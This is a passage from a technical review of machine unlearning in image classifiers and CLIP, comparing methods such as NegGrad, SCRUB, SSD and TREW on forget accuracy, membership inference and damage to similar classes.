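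Foster and colleagues compute Fᵢ once, after which the owner can discard the training pictures. In *One-Shot Machine Unlearning with Mnemonic Code*, Yamashita, Yamada and Shibata (2023) reduce the need for pictures further. During the original training, they add one random-noise image per class, labeled as that class. To remove a class, they use the noise images to compute each weight's importance for the target class and for the other classes, then change the weight in proportion to the ratio of the two importances. Squared gradients do not show whether to raise or lower a weight, so they try both and keep the better network.

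| Algorithm | Target pictures | Retained pictures |
|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | Throughout | None |
| Random labelling | Throughout | Optional |
| NegGrad+, SalUn, SCRUB | Throughout | Throughout |
| UNSIR | None | A sample, for the repair |
| SSD | Once, to measure importance | Once, to measure importance |

### The usual benchmark and membership inference

In a typical test, researchers train a network such as ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, then remove one class. They report forget accuracy, retain accuracy and the result of a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a picture was in the training set. The attack relies on networks' tendency to be more confident about pictures they trained on than about new ones.

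Membership inference was designed to test whether a model was trained on a particular picture, using the extra confidence that such training produces. Forget accuracy is of little use for this. When Fan and colleagues deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training pictures and retrained a ResNet-18 on the rest, it still labelled 94.8% of the deleted pictures correctly. An unlearning algorithm should therefore leave forget accuracy high and remove only the extra confidence that came from training on the deleted pictures.

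In their basic attack, Kurmanji and colleagues train a small classifier to tell deleted pictures from unseen ones by the network's loss on each. Its accuracy should be about 50% if the deletion worked. When they removed a CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet, the attack was right 71.1% of the time on the original network, 69.6% after NegGrad+, 52.2% after SCRUB and 49.3% on a retrained model. NegGrad+ therefore left detectable information about the deleted pictures in the network.

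A network can pass a membership inference attack and still recognise the deleted class. Gao and colleagues therefore consider the attack irrelevant to class removal, where they care about whether anyone can recover the knowledge. Kurmanji and colleagues use it only for user privacy. To remove a bias, they want the highest possible error on the deleted pictures, but for privacy an unusually high error can reveal that someone asked for a deletion. Their privacy version of SCRUB therefore saves a copy of the network after each pass. It then goes back to the copy whose error on the deleted pictures is closest to the final network's error on unseen pictures of the same kind.

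A more demanding attack compares unlearned networks with retrained ones. Kodge and colleagues trained eight networks on all of CIFAR-100 and removed a class from each, then trained eight more without that class. The attack learned to tell which group a network belonged to from its outputs on a picture. This test is closer to the definition of class unlearning. Their singular-value method beat the best alternative by 1.8 points on it. But the attack requires training sixteen networks, which would take a lot of compute on ImageNet.

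Membership scores from different studies are hard to compare because their targets differ. Fan and colleagues aim for a score as close as possible to a retrained model's, Kurmanji and colleagues aim for 50%, and Kodge and colleagues aim for 100% on the simpler test they use for their main comparison.

### Results for ten target classes

Kodge and colleagues repeated each removal for ten target classes, which few other studies do. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across the ten classes. "SVD" is their own singular-value method.

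| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: retain | Forget | ImageNet, VGG11: retain | Forget | ImageNet, vision transformer: retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 ± 0.3 | 94.9 ± 2.8 | 68.6 ± 0.0 | 72.6 ± 25.9 | 80.0 ± 0.0 | 80.6 ± 19.9 |
| Retrained | 94.8 ± 0.5 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| NegGrad | 69.9 ± 10.2 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| NegGrad+ | 89.9 ± 1.4 | 0.9 ± 1.9 | 66.4 ± 1.3 | 8.8 ± 11.5 | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 0 |
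| UNSIR | 92.2 ± 0.7 | 10.9 ± 8.8 | 43.6 ± 0.6 | 0 | 56.0 ± 3.5 | 38.8 ± 34.1 |
| SCRUB | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 0 | 67.3 ± 0.3 | 0 | 78.7 ± 0.1 | 2.0 ± 4.0 |
| SSD | 85.8 ± 25.8 | 4.4 ± 12.8 | 64.4 ± 6.1 | 0 | 79.9 ± 0.1 | 0.2 ± 0.6 |
| SVD | 94.2 ± 0.5 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 0.6 ± 1.4 | 78.5 ± 0.8 | 0.2 ± 0.6 |

SSD did best on the vision transformer. Its forget accuracy of 0.2% amounts to one recognised picture out of 500, given 50 validation pictures per class. On CIFAR-10, its retain accuracy varied widely. The figures are consistent with nine removals that left the network at about 94% and one that left it at about 12%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. Testing only one target class would probably not have revealed this failure.

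SSD's results also depended on the number of retained pictures. The table shows its ImageNet results with 9,990, or ten per class. With one per class, as SVD used, SSD's retain accuracy on the vision transformer fell to 55.0% and its forget accuracy rose to 20.2%.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. Kodge and colleagues chose the learning rates for NegGrad, NegGrad+ and UNSIR on one target class and reused them for the others, while their own method includes a search over its settings. They also limited SCRUB's training to match their own method's computing budget. UNSIR's poor results on ImageNet may therefore be due as much to its settings as to the algorithm.

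Kodge and colleagues had no retrained ImageNet models, so they assumed that the pattern from CIFAR would hold on ImageNet: high retain accuracy, zero forget accuracy and a membership score of 100%. This assumption is reasonable for forget accuracy, but the 1.5-point loss on the retained classes is measured only against the original model.

The membership scores are harder to interpret. Kodge and colleagues trained the attack to distinguish training and test pictures of the retained classes by the network's confidence. They then applied it to the target's training pictures and reported the share it classified as unseen. SCRUB scored 99.9% on VGG11 and 0% on the vision transformer, although it removed the target almost completely from both. SSD's average on VGG11 was 60%, with a standard deviation of 51.64. Ten scores between 0 and 100 can produce those figures only if six are 100 and four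 are 0.

Such all-or-nothing results suggest a problem with the test, an attack trained only on retained pictures. The network is confident about most of these, but after a successful removal its confidence in the target label is close to zero, far outside the range the attack was trained on. Whether the attack classifies pictures with that label as "seen" or "unseen" may then depend on small details of how it extrapolates.

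### Results from 2026

Gao and colleagues compared most of the same algorithms with retrained models on three datasets. The table gives retain accuracy followed by forget accuracy, in per cent, after one class was removed.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 / 94.0 | 74.6 / 74.4 | 65.3 / 58.8 |
| Retrained | 94.7 / 0 | 76.0 / 0 | 66.5 / 0 |
| Fine-tuning on retained classes | 94.3 / 47.7 | 74.1 / 53.2 | 65.3 / 37.6 |
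| NegGrad+ | 92.9 / 0 | 69.9 / 0 | 58.0 / 0 |
| Random labelling | 92.9 / 0 | 72.3 / 0 | 65.5 / 0.4 |
| SalUn | 93.2 / 0 | 73.0 / 0 | 65.5 / 0.4 |
| SCRUB | 91.4 / 0 | 73.7 / 0.2 | 65.4 / 1.2 |
| UNSIR | 91.8 / 0.5 | 73.8 / 3.8 | 64.7 / 0 |
| SVD | 92.0 / 0 | 71.1 / 0 | 64.4 / 2.0 |

After fine-tuning on the retained classes alone, the network still recognised much of the target class, probably because it already classified the retained images well and so changed little during training. In the pruning experiments, forget accuracy stayed at zero after similar fine-tuning, but pruning had already damaged the network.

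Every dedicated algorithm brought forget accuracy below 4%, and all except NegGrad+ kept retain accuracy within five points of the retrained model's. By these scores, removing one class from a small dataset is nearly solved. Removing several classes at once is harder for some methods. When Gao and colleagues removed 20 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, forget accuracy was 1.0% after random labelling, 9.7% after UNSIR and 59.0% after SVD.

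In *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning*, Pathak and Das (2026) report even better scores for a new method, GPPU. It averages each picture's features with those of the most similar pictures, and takes the mean of the results for the target class as a direction g. It then fine-tunes the last layers to reduce (z · g)² on target pictures, where z is the feature vector, while keeping the ordinary loss low on retained ones. When they removed cats from a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, forget accuracy fell from 94.2% to 0.1% and retain accuracy from 94.1% to 93.5%. They did not compare GPPU with a retrained model, and they tested only one target class per dataset. Their stated goal is chance accuracy on the target class, which would be 10% on CIFAR-10, whereas a model retrained without that class would score zero.

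Results for the same algorithm vary more between studies than results for different algorithms vary within Gao and colleagues' table. In Pathak and Das's CIFAR-10 test, SalUn had a forget accuracy of 12.4% and a retain accuracy of 86.4%, compared with 0% and 93.2% in Gao and colleagues' test. UNSIR's forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.9% in Kodge and colleagues' test and 0.5% in Gao and colleagues' test. Differences in networks and settings probably explain much of this variation, so a small lead in one table is weak evidence that an algorithm is better.

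### The negative-bias baseline

The simplest baseline sets the target class's bias in the classification head to minus one million, which requires no training or images. Forget accuracy is then zero. Retain accuracy cannot fall, because each retained class competes with one fewer class, and it may rise slightly if the original network mistook some retained images for the target.

This baseline's retain accuracy is therefore at least as high as the original model's. It beats every unlearning algorithm in all three settings of Kodge and colleagues' table, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in Gao and colleagues' table. On Tiny ImageNet, a few algorithms score about 0.2 points above the original model.

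The baseline may also look convincing in other output tests. It gives a picture of a Tibetan terrier the label that previously came second, most likely a similar breed, much as a retrained model would. Random labelling, which does change the features, should match the retrained model's labels less closely. A membership attack that uses only the network's confidence in the target label can do no better than chance, because that confidence is practically zero for every target picture, whether or not the picture was in the training set.

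Yet the baseline leaves the features untouched, and real algorithms can work in much the same way. In a well-trained network, the features of each class often cluster tightly around their mean, and the head's weights for that class point towards that mean. Gao and colleagues proved that, under an idealised version of this pattern, changing only the head can bring forget accuracy close to zero while preserving retain accuracy. They then ran existing unlearning algorithms on the head alone, with all other layers frozen, and got accuracy scores comparable to those of the full versions. Linear probes can also recover the target from many of the networks that the full versions produced.

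Forget accuracy is useful mainly for detecting failed removals. If an edited model recognises 39% of target pictures and a retrained model would recognise none, the removal has failed. If both recognise none, the removal may have changed the features thoroughly or not at all. Retain accuracy likewise reveals broad damage, but not whether the model has stopped recognising a few breeds.

### Classes named by text in CLIP

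CLIP turns a picture into a vector v and each candidate class name into a vector t, all of length one, and chooses the name with the highest cosine similarity, v · t. It has no head with one output per class, so there is no bias to change. The user supplies the names. An online service could reject "Tibetan terrier", but someone who has the weights can enter that name or a description such as "a shaggy dog from Tibet".

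Forget accuracy depends on the list of class names CLIP chooses from, so a forget accuracy of zero on one list does not imply zero on another. Suppose that after an edit, a photograph of a Tibetan terrier has a similarity of 0.25 with "Tibetan terrier", 0.28 with "Lhasa Apso" and 0.12 with "school bus". CLIP labels the photograph "Lhasa Apso" if the list contains all three names, but correctly labels it "Tibetan terrier" if "Lhasa Apso" is left out.

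In *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2025) removed individual celebrities from CLIP. With their method, SLUG, they try to increase the average of 1 − v · t over pairs of a target picture and its caption, which pushes the picture's vector v and the caption's vector t apart. CLIP's own training loss also depends on mismatched pairs, and raising that loss on the target did not work well.

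SLUG changes only one layer. For each layer, it computes the gradient of the loss on target pairs and the gradient of CLIP's ordinary loss on retained pairs. It looks for a layer where the target gradient is large relative to the weights and nearly perpendicular to the retained gradient, so that a step along the target gradient should have little effect on the retained loss. It then moves that layer's weights along the target gradient, which it computes only once, and finds the step size with a ten-step search. The search used 5% of the test set, so the final scores are not completely independent of the tuning.

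The original CLIP model ranked the correct celebrity first for 73.1% of target pictures and in the top five for 92.2%. SLUG reduced both figures to zero and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 60.1% to 60.0%. SSD also reduced both to zero, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy to 51.8%.

Results for gradient ascent, the CLIP version of NegGrad, depended heavily on the learning rate. At 10⁻⁶, forget accuracy (how often the right name came first for target pictures) was zero, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 35.9%. At 10⁻⁷, forget accuracy was still zero, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 60.0%, as high as with SLUG. The main differences from SLUG were that the right name remained among the top five for 4.9% of target pictures and that recognition of other celebrities suffered more. With SalUn at 10⁻⁷, the right name came first for 3.3% of target pictures and among the top five for 15.7%. Top-five accuracy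 is a useful extra check because a name that comes second or third could come first if there were fewer names to choose from.

It is also unclear what forget accuracy a successful removal from CLIP should produce. The models in these tests were trained on about 400 million pairs of pictures and text, so retraining one for each removal would be extremely expensive, and a retrained model would not necessarily score zero. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, removed classes from classifiers they had built by fine-tuning a pretrained network. On a set of traffic-sign photographs, the pretrained network recognised 81.8% of target pictures before any fine-tuning. The retrained model still recognised 41.8%, presumably because it started from the same pretrained network. Its accuracy on the retained classes was only 57.5%, against 99.2% for the original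 classifier, so it was far from fully trained, and longer training might have lowered the 41.8%. NegGrad scored zero on the target in the same test, which means it removed too much if the retrained model is the standard.

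## Measurements of damage to similar classes

Removing the Tibetan terrier from ImageNet classifiers harmed the most similar classes far more than retain accuracy suggests. Kodge and colleagues found the five wrong classes that each original network most often assigned to pictures of Tibetan terriers. A base-size vision transformer classified about 10% of these pictures as Shih Tzus and 8% as Lhasa Apsos. The researchers measured accuracy on pictures of the five classes before and after removing the Tibetan terrier with their singular-value method.

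The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the transformers' names, B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number is the width of each image patch in pixels. Forget accuracy was zero in every network.

| Network | Retained classes, before | After | Five most confused classes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 80.8 | 54.4 |
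| ViT-L/16 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.5 | 83.9 | 69.6 | 25.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 73.5 | 70.3 | 67.6 | 30.4 |
| ViT-L/32 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.2 | 54.0 |

### Five classes in a 999-class average

The five most confused classes lost an average of 49.2 points each in VGG11 and 26.4 in ViT-B/16. These losses lower the average over 999 classes by only 0.25 points (49.2 × 5 / 999) in VGG11 and 0.13 in ViT-B/16. Retain accuracy fell by 3.3 and 1.1 points, so most of the drop came from the other 994 classes. Those classes lost an average of about 3.1 points each in VGG11 and 1.0 in ViT-B/16. The five most confused classes lost roughly 16 and 27 times as much.

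The network with the highest retain accuracy can still do badly on similar classes. After the removal, ViT-H/14 had the highest retain accuracy of the six networks but recognised only a quarter of the pictures from the five similar classes. ViT-L/16 recognised 68% of those pictures, although its retain accuracy was 5.3 points lower.

The method's search for good settings also gives no extra weight to similar classes. It maximises retain accuracy × (1 − forget accuracy), which was about 65.3 for VGG11. A setting that spared all five similar classes but left a forget accuracy of 1% would score 65.5 × 0.99 ≈ 64.9, so the search would reject it. Adding a term for accuracy on similar classes would be an easy improvement.

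The losses are too large to be sampling error. On the 250 validation pictures of the five classes, VGG11's correct answers fell from 159 to 36. But the experiment covers only one target class and one removal method, and it has no retrained network for comparison. Even with the same method and target, the transformers' losses ranged from 11.6 to 44.0 points, so these figures are not a reliable guide to the losses for another breed or method.

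### Similar classes missing from the retained pictures

The damage to a similar class also depends on whether the person making the edit takes steps to protect it. In Kodge and colleagues' test without dog pictures, accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 points. This loss was visible in the average because removing cats left only nine CIFAR-10 classes. On ImageNet, the same loss in one class would lower retain accuracy by 0.014 points.

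Dogs, the class the original network most often confused with cats, were at greatest risk, but its rates of confusion with cats predicted damage to the other classes poorly. The rate was 8.0% for dogs and 3.1% for birds, the next highest. Leaving out the bird pictures did not lower accuracy on birds, while leaving out the ship pictures lowered accuracy on ships by 1.7 points, although the network almost never confused ships with cats. In the ordinary version of the experiment, which included dog pictures, dogs were still the only class with fewer correct answers after the removal.

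### Why damage grows with similarity

Removing a concept can damage similar classes because changing the weights affects every picture that shares the features involved. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, call this localized collateral forgetting. They define the damage as the difference from a retrained model and show that it is concentrated on examples close to the deleted ones in feature space.

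The simplest case is linear regression, in which a model predicts a number θ · x from the features x. Suppose that an engineer deletes one example, with features x_f, and runs gradient ascent on it, as NegGrad does. If e is the model's current error on that example, each step changes the weights to

θ ← θ + 2ηe x_f

The prediction for a retained example x_q therefore changes by 2ηe(x_q · x_f), where the dot product x_q · x_f is the overlap between the two examples. If the overlap is zero, the prediction does not change. Each step increases the error on the deleted example, and if the overlap is not zero, the prediction for the retained example changes by a fixed proportion of that increase.

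Dolgova and Stich prove that after T steps, with many training examples, the expected squared error on x_q exceeds that of a retrained model by approximately

(x_q · x_f)² × [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)ᵀ − 1) / ‖x_f‖²]² × σ²

Here the superscript T is the number of steps, ‖x_f‖ is the length of x_f, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the training data. Only the first factor depends on the retained example, so the damage grows with the square of the overlap.

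For example, suppose the deleted picture of a Tibetan terrier has features (1, 0), a retained picture of a Lhasa Apso has (0.8, 0.6), and a retained picture of a school bus has (0.2, 0.98). All three vectors have length of about one. With η = 0.05, ten steps and a noise variance of 1, the factor in square brackets is 1.1¹⁰ − 1 = 1.59, and its square is 2.54.

| Retained picture | Overlap | Squared overlap | Excess error after 10 steps | After 20 steps |
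|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lhasa Apso | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.63 | 21.0 |
| School bus | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1.3 |

Excess error is proportional to the square of the overlap. The Lhasa Apso's overlap is four times as large, so its excess error is sixteen times as large. Running gradient ascent for longer multiplies both errors by the same factor. An example with an overlap of −0.8 would have the same excess error as the Lhasa Apso, because squaring removes the sign.

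Random labelling has a similar effect. Dolgova and Stich analysed it in logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, and found that the damage to a retained example depends on how much of its feature vector lies in the space spanned by the deleted examples. Training on all the retained examples at the same time can, in an idealised limit, restore the retrained model's predictions on those examples, but not necessarily on new pictures that resemble the deleted ones. To detect this damage, a tester needs held-out pictures of neighbour classes.

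### Tests on digits and couches

These proofs concern linear models, but Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in neural networks. When they removed the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, the digits with features closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. This happened with both gradient ascent and random labelling.

In their main experiments, they trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and deleted only half of the training pictures of couches. A network retrained on the remaining pictures should still recognise couches, though less well. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning, one of the methods compared, uses a statistical approximation to estimate how the weights would change if the deleted pictures had been absent.

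| Method | All test pictures | Deleted couches | Retained training couches | Unseen couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 72.1 | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5 | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labelling | 67.9 | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| SalUn | 67.9 | 67.2 | 81.2 | 43.0 |
| Local teacher | 70.8 | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

After influence unlearning, the network's accuracy was within 0.6 points of the retrained network's on the whole test set but 17.6 points lower on unseen couches. The gap was much wider when Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couches. The retrained network recognised 98.8% of the remaining training couches. The network after influence unlearning recognised only 17.6% of them, although its accuracy on all the retained training pictures was still 97.8%.

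These results are good evidence that damage concentrates near the deleted pictures. They are weaker evidence about damage to similar classes, because the pictures most similar to a deleted picture of a couch are usually of other couches. Removing the whole class would leave armchairs and beds as the nearest neighbours, and the damage to them could be smaller.

### Labels from a local teacher

The last row of the table is for local teacher distillation, Dolgova and Stich's remedy. Random labels do harm partly because they contradict what a retrained network would predict. Those predictions would be the ideal labels, but getting them would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. The method approximates them with the predictions of a small teacher network trained only on retained pictures similar to the deleted ones.

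To find similar pictures, the method averages the original network's features for the deleted pictures and selects the 1,000 retained pictures closest to that average. It trains a ResNet-8 teacher on them with their correct labels, then records the three highest probabilities the teacher assigns to each deleted picture. Finally, it trains the original network to reproduce those probabilities on the deleted pictures and to classify the retained ones correctly.

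The choice of training pictures strongly affected how many deleted couches the teacher recognised. A teacher trained on the nearest pictures recognised 47.9% of them, almost exactly as many as the retrained network, while one trained on random retained pictures recognised 0.3%. Dolgova and Stich also trained a teacher on the original network's frozen features instead of the images. It recognised 98.5% of the deleted couches, because those features already reflected the deleted pictures.

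The remedy brought the network closer to the retrained one on both the deleted couches and the retained training couches. The benefit is less clear on unseen couches, where the network was still 6.6 points below the retrained one, no better than SalUn. Random labelling came closer, perhaps because it had removed less. The whole procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

If someone removed an entire breed this way, the teacher would not be trained on any Tibetan terriers and would probably label the deleted pictures as a mixture of Lhasa Apso, Shih Tzu and other breeds. Those labels should be closer to a retrained network's predictions than random labels are. Dolgova and Stich tested the method only on partial deletions, so its effect on neighbour classes when a whole breed is removed is unknown.

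### Comparing with the original and with retraining

Kodge and colleagues compared results on the five similar classes only with those of the original network. This can hide part of the damage, because removing a class also removes a competing answer, which should make similar classes easier to recognise.

Suppose the original network correctly labels 70 out of 100 pictures of Lhasa Apsos. It labels 12 as Tibetan terriers, and for 8 of those its second choice is "Lhasa Apso". Blocking the answer "Tibetan terrier" would raise the number of correct answers to 78. An edit that leaves the number at 70 has therefore cancelled out a gain of 8 points, and comparing it only with the original network would hide this damage.

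A small experiment by Kodge and colleagues shows this gain. They trained a network to classify points from four overlapping clusters centred on the corners of a square, and then edited it to remove one cluster. The original network was 95.6% accurate on all four clusters. On the remaining three, a retrained network was 97.3% accurate and the edited network was 97.4% accurate. The layout of the clusters suggests that the gain is mostly in the two next to the removed one. With ideal boundaries, accuracy on those two would rise from about 95.5% to 97.6%, while accuracy on the opposite cluster would hardly change.

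Retraining without the target can also make similar classes harder to recognise, if the target's pictures helped the network learn features that those classes need. Comparing an edited network with the original shows what users will notice, and comparing it with a retrained network shows how much of that change comes from the editing method. If retraining on the other 999 classes would have made the five similar classes easier to recognise, then compared with the retrained network, VGG11's loss would be larger than 49.2 points.

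When retraining takes too much compute, the negative-bias baseline can partly substitute for it. A tester blocks the target's label in a copy of the original network and measures accuracy on the neighbour classes again. This shows how much accuracy those classes gain when a competing label is removed, but not the effect of training without the target's pictures.

### Where the removed class's pictures go

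A classifier that can no longer output "Tibetan terrier" must give pictures of that breed another label. Kodge and colleagues' edited CIFAR-10 network labelled many of the cats as dogs, as did the retrained network. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) found that a ResNet-18 retrained without automobiles labelled most automobiles as trucks, and that its features for the two classes overlapped.

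They turned this pattern into a test, the class membership inference attack. It asks whether someone with access to a network could tell that its training once included the removed class. For automobiles and trucks, the test works as follows:

1. Take a retrained network's score for "truck" on test pictures of all the retained classes.
2. Train a simple classifier to separate trucks from the other retained classes using only that score.
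3. Apply this classifier to pictures of automobiles and record the share that it accepts as trucks.
4. Repeat the first three steps for every other retained class. The class with the highest share is the target's nearest neighbour.
5. Measure the share for that neighbour in the unlearned network too. A large gap from the retrained networks gives the unlearning away.

The table shows the percentage of target pictures that the simple classifier accepted as the nearest neighbour. These figures do not include accuracy on the retained classes.

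| Network | 8s accepted as 3s | Automobiles accepted as trucks | Beavers accepted as shrews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 74.6 | 90.1 | 74.9 |
| TREW | 71.3 | 83.6 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning on retained classes | 58.7 | 76.7 | 56.8 |
| Singular-value method | 49.6 | 52.2 | 39.2 |
| Random labelling | 46.1 | 35.2 | 11.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| SCRUB | 8.1 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| SalUn | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

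The low figures make sense for random labelling and SalUn, which spread an automobile's probability evenly over the other classes. They also make sense for SCRUB, which pushes the network away from the original network's answers and may also lower the score for "truck". Such a network may no longer recognise automobiles and still fail the test, because the test measures how closely it resembles a retrained network rather than whether it still recognises automobiles.

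### Imitating the retrained model's answers

The second row of the table is Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' own method, tilted reweighting (TREW). It trains the network to give the target's pictures the probabilities that a retrained network might give them. It first sets the target's probability to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1, which is exactly what the negative-bias baseline does to the outputs. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that retrained networks favour the most similar classes more strongly than this. TREW therefore multiplies each remaining probability p(k) by a factor that grows with the class's similarity to the target, sₖ, and rescales again:

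q(k) = p(k)e^(βsₖ) / Σⱼ p(j)e^(βsⱼ)

The sum covers the retained classes. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two classes' weight vectors in the head, and β is 10 in the main experiments.

Suppose that after the first step, a picture of a Tibetan terrier has probabilities of 50% for Lhasa Apso, 30% for Shih Tzu and 20% for a dissimilar class. If the similarities are 0.3, 0.25 and 0, the probabilities become 72%, 26% and 1%. The network then trains on these values for pictures of the target class and on the correct labels for the retained pictures.

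On CIFAR-10, TREW kept 94.3% accuracy on the retained classes, against 94.8% for retraining. It also came closest to retraining on the new attack, which is unsurprising because it was designed to target what the attack measures. A stronger attack, which compares unlearned and retrained networks' outputs on individual pictures, still identified TREW's networks 71.1% of the time, SCRUB's 71.9% and SalUn's 97.5%, where chance is 50%.

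Matching a retrained network this closely lowers the precision of the class that absorbs the target's pictures, meaning the share of its labels that are correct. Suppose that a network labels 45 test pictures "Lhasa Apso" and 35 of these labels are correct. The other ten pictures include four Tibetan terriers. After the Tibetan terrier class is removed, 30 Tibetan terriers receive the label. Even if the network still labels 35 Lhasa Apsos correctly, it now uses the label 71 times, and its precision falls from 78% to 49%.

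Retain accuracy does not reflect this loss of precision, because it is measured only on pictures of retained classes. A retrained network would lose precision in the same way, so the loss is not necessarily a fault in the edit. It still matters to users who expect some of their pictures to show Tibetan terriers, and they may prefer a classifier that can decline to answer.

### Dog breeds in CLIP

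CLIP, which chooses the class name most similar to a picture, can stop recognizing an entire group of related classes with little effect on its average accuracy on other classes. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, removed some dog breeds from a CLIP model and tested it on 99 ImageNet dog breeds. The removal methods could use pictures of the breeds being removed but not of the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

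| Method | Target breeds | Other breeds | Average on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.4 | 65.6 | 83.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 1.6 | 78.6 |
| SalUn | 34.8 | 46.5 | 81.8 |
| Tan and Gong's method | 2.0 | 54.6 | 82.5 |

Gradient ascent left the model almost unable to name any of the breeds, yet average accuracy on the other datasets fell by less than five points. Tan and Gong's method is gentler because it stops changing the model for a picture once another breed's name scores higher than the correct one by a set margin. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other breeds and of broader categories such as "retriever". Accuracy on the other breeds still fell by 11 points.

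The loss was smaller when the original model had lower confidence on the target breeds. In two further tests with the same method, Tan and Gong chose breeds that the model recognised with medium and low confidence, and accuracy on the other breeds fell by 8.5 and 4.3 points respectively. Testing a removal method on a single target class could therefore make it look safer or more harmful than it usually is.

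Low damage to similar breeds can also mean that the removal failed. Tan and Gong tested models edited with ImageNet pictures on Oxford Pets, a separate collection of pet photographs. Their own method removed only 27% of the original accuracy on the target breeds, and the classes meant to be kept retained 98% of theirs on average. A version of gradient ascent with a penalty on other changes removed 85% of the accuracy on the target breeds, but the other classes retained only 85% of theirs.

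### When distant classes suffer more

Similar classes are not always damaged most. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, removed marmosets from a CLIP model and tested it on three other kinds of monkey. In a second experiment, they removed box turtles and tested the model on three other kinds of turtle. The results below are for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, in per cent.

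| Method | Marmosets | Other monkeys | ImageNet, after removing marmosets | Box turtles | Other turtles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0 | 54.7 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 70.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.9 | 32.2 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the other three kinds | 2.5 | 87.1 | 25.6 | 0 | 72.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0 | 50.2 | 54.5 | 0 | 69.4 |

Gradient ascent damaged recognition of the related animals most. The captions probably contributed, because the training paired pictures of marmosets with the word "monkey", and pushing these pictures away from that word could easily affect other monkeys. Fine-tuning on the other monkeys made them easier to recognise, but accuracy on ImageNet as a whole fell by more than half. As in the cat and dog experiment, the damage was worst in classes that the retained pictures did not protect.

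Zhang and colleagues combine three steps to limit both kinds of damage. They train only the layers that matter much more for the target than for its relatives, then train on pictures of the relatives, and finally average the new weights with the original ones. This preserved most of the accuracy on the other monkeys and turtles. But accuracy on ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs of everyday objects, fell from 68.9% to 45.2% after they removed marmosets. Because the training included pictures of the other monkeys, the accuracy on those monkeys does not show how the edit would affect a similar animal left out of this training.

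The choice of test sets can make damage to similar classes disappear from view. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, used a version of SSD to remove Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog-breed photographs, from CLIP. They wanted a model that had to learn the breeds afresh from a few examples. To check for damage, they measured the accuracy lost on five other datasets and combined the losses:

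total loss = Σ wᵢ × (accuracy lost on dataset i)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are smaller for datasets more similar to the one removed. This is reasonable for measuring the loss of unrelated knowledge, but it gives less weight to the damage that a test of neighbour classes is meant to detect. The total was between 2.2 and 2.3 points for every similarity measure used, and equal weights gave almost the same result. The five datasets covered food, satellite images, textures, scenes and plant diseases, so none tested animals closely related to dogs.

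Kravets and colleagues also compared their edit with retraining, which is impractical for the full CLIP model. They trained small CLIP models on ImageNet with and without all the dogs, then removed the dogs from the model that had seen them. The edited model scored 4.3% on dogs and 55% on the other classes, while the model trained without dogs scored 6% and 48%. Results for birds and vehicles followed the same pattern, with smaller gaps on the other classes. By this standard, the edit did no overall damage to the other classes. The reference models had fewer training pictures, which may explain part of their lower scores on those classes. The scores are also averages over all the other classes, so they do not show whether dogs' closest relatives, such as wolves and foxes, were recognised as well as the rest.

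## Recovery tests on models that appear to have forgotten

A forget accuracy of zero does not show whether an edit changed the features or only the head. In a recovery test, the tester gives the edited network a new way to recognise the target and measures how much of the lost accuracy comes back.

### How the tests work

Gao and colleagues train their linear probes on the features of all the training pictures, with the target pictures under their original label, and measure accuracy on test pictures. High accuracy on the target class means that some set of head weights can still identify it, regardless of how the old head classified it.

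A nearest-class-centre test involves no training. The tester averages the features of each class's training pictures to get a centre μₖ, and gives each test picture the label of the closest centre:

answer = the class k with the smallest ‖z − μₖ‖

where z is the picture's feature vector. A probe can put most of its weight on a few informative features, whereas this distance counts every feature equally. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that the target's pictures still form a compact cluster.

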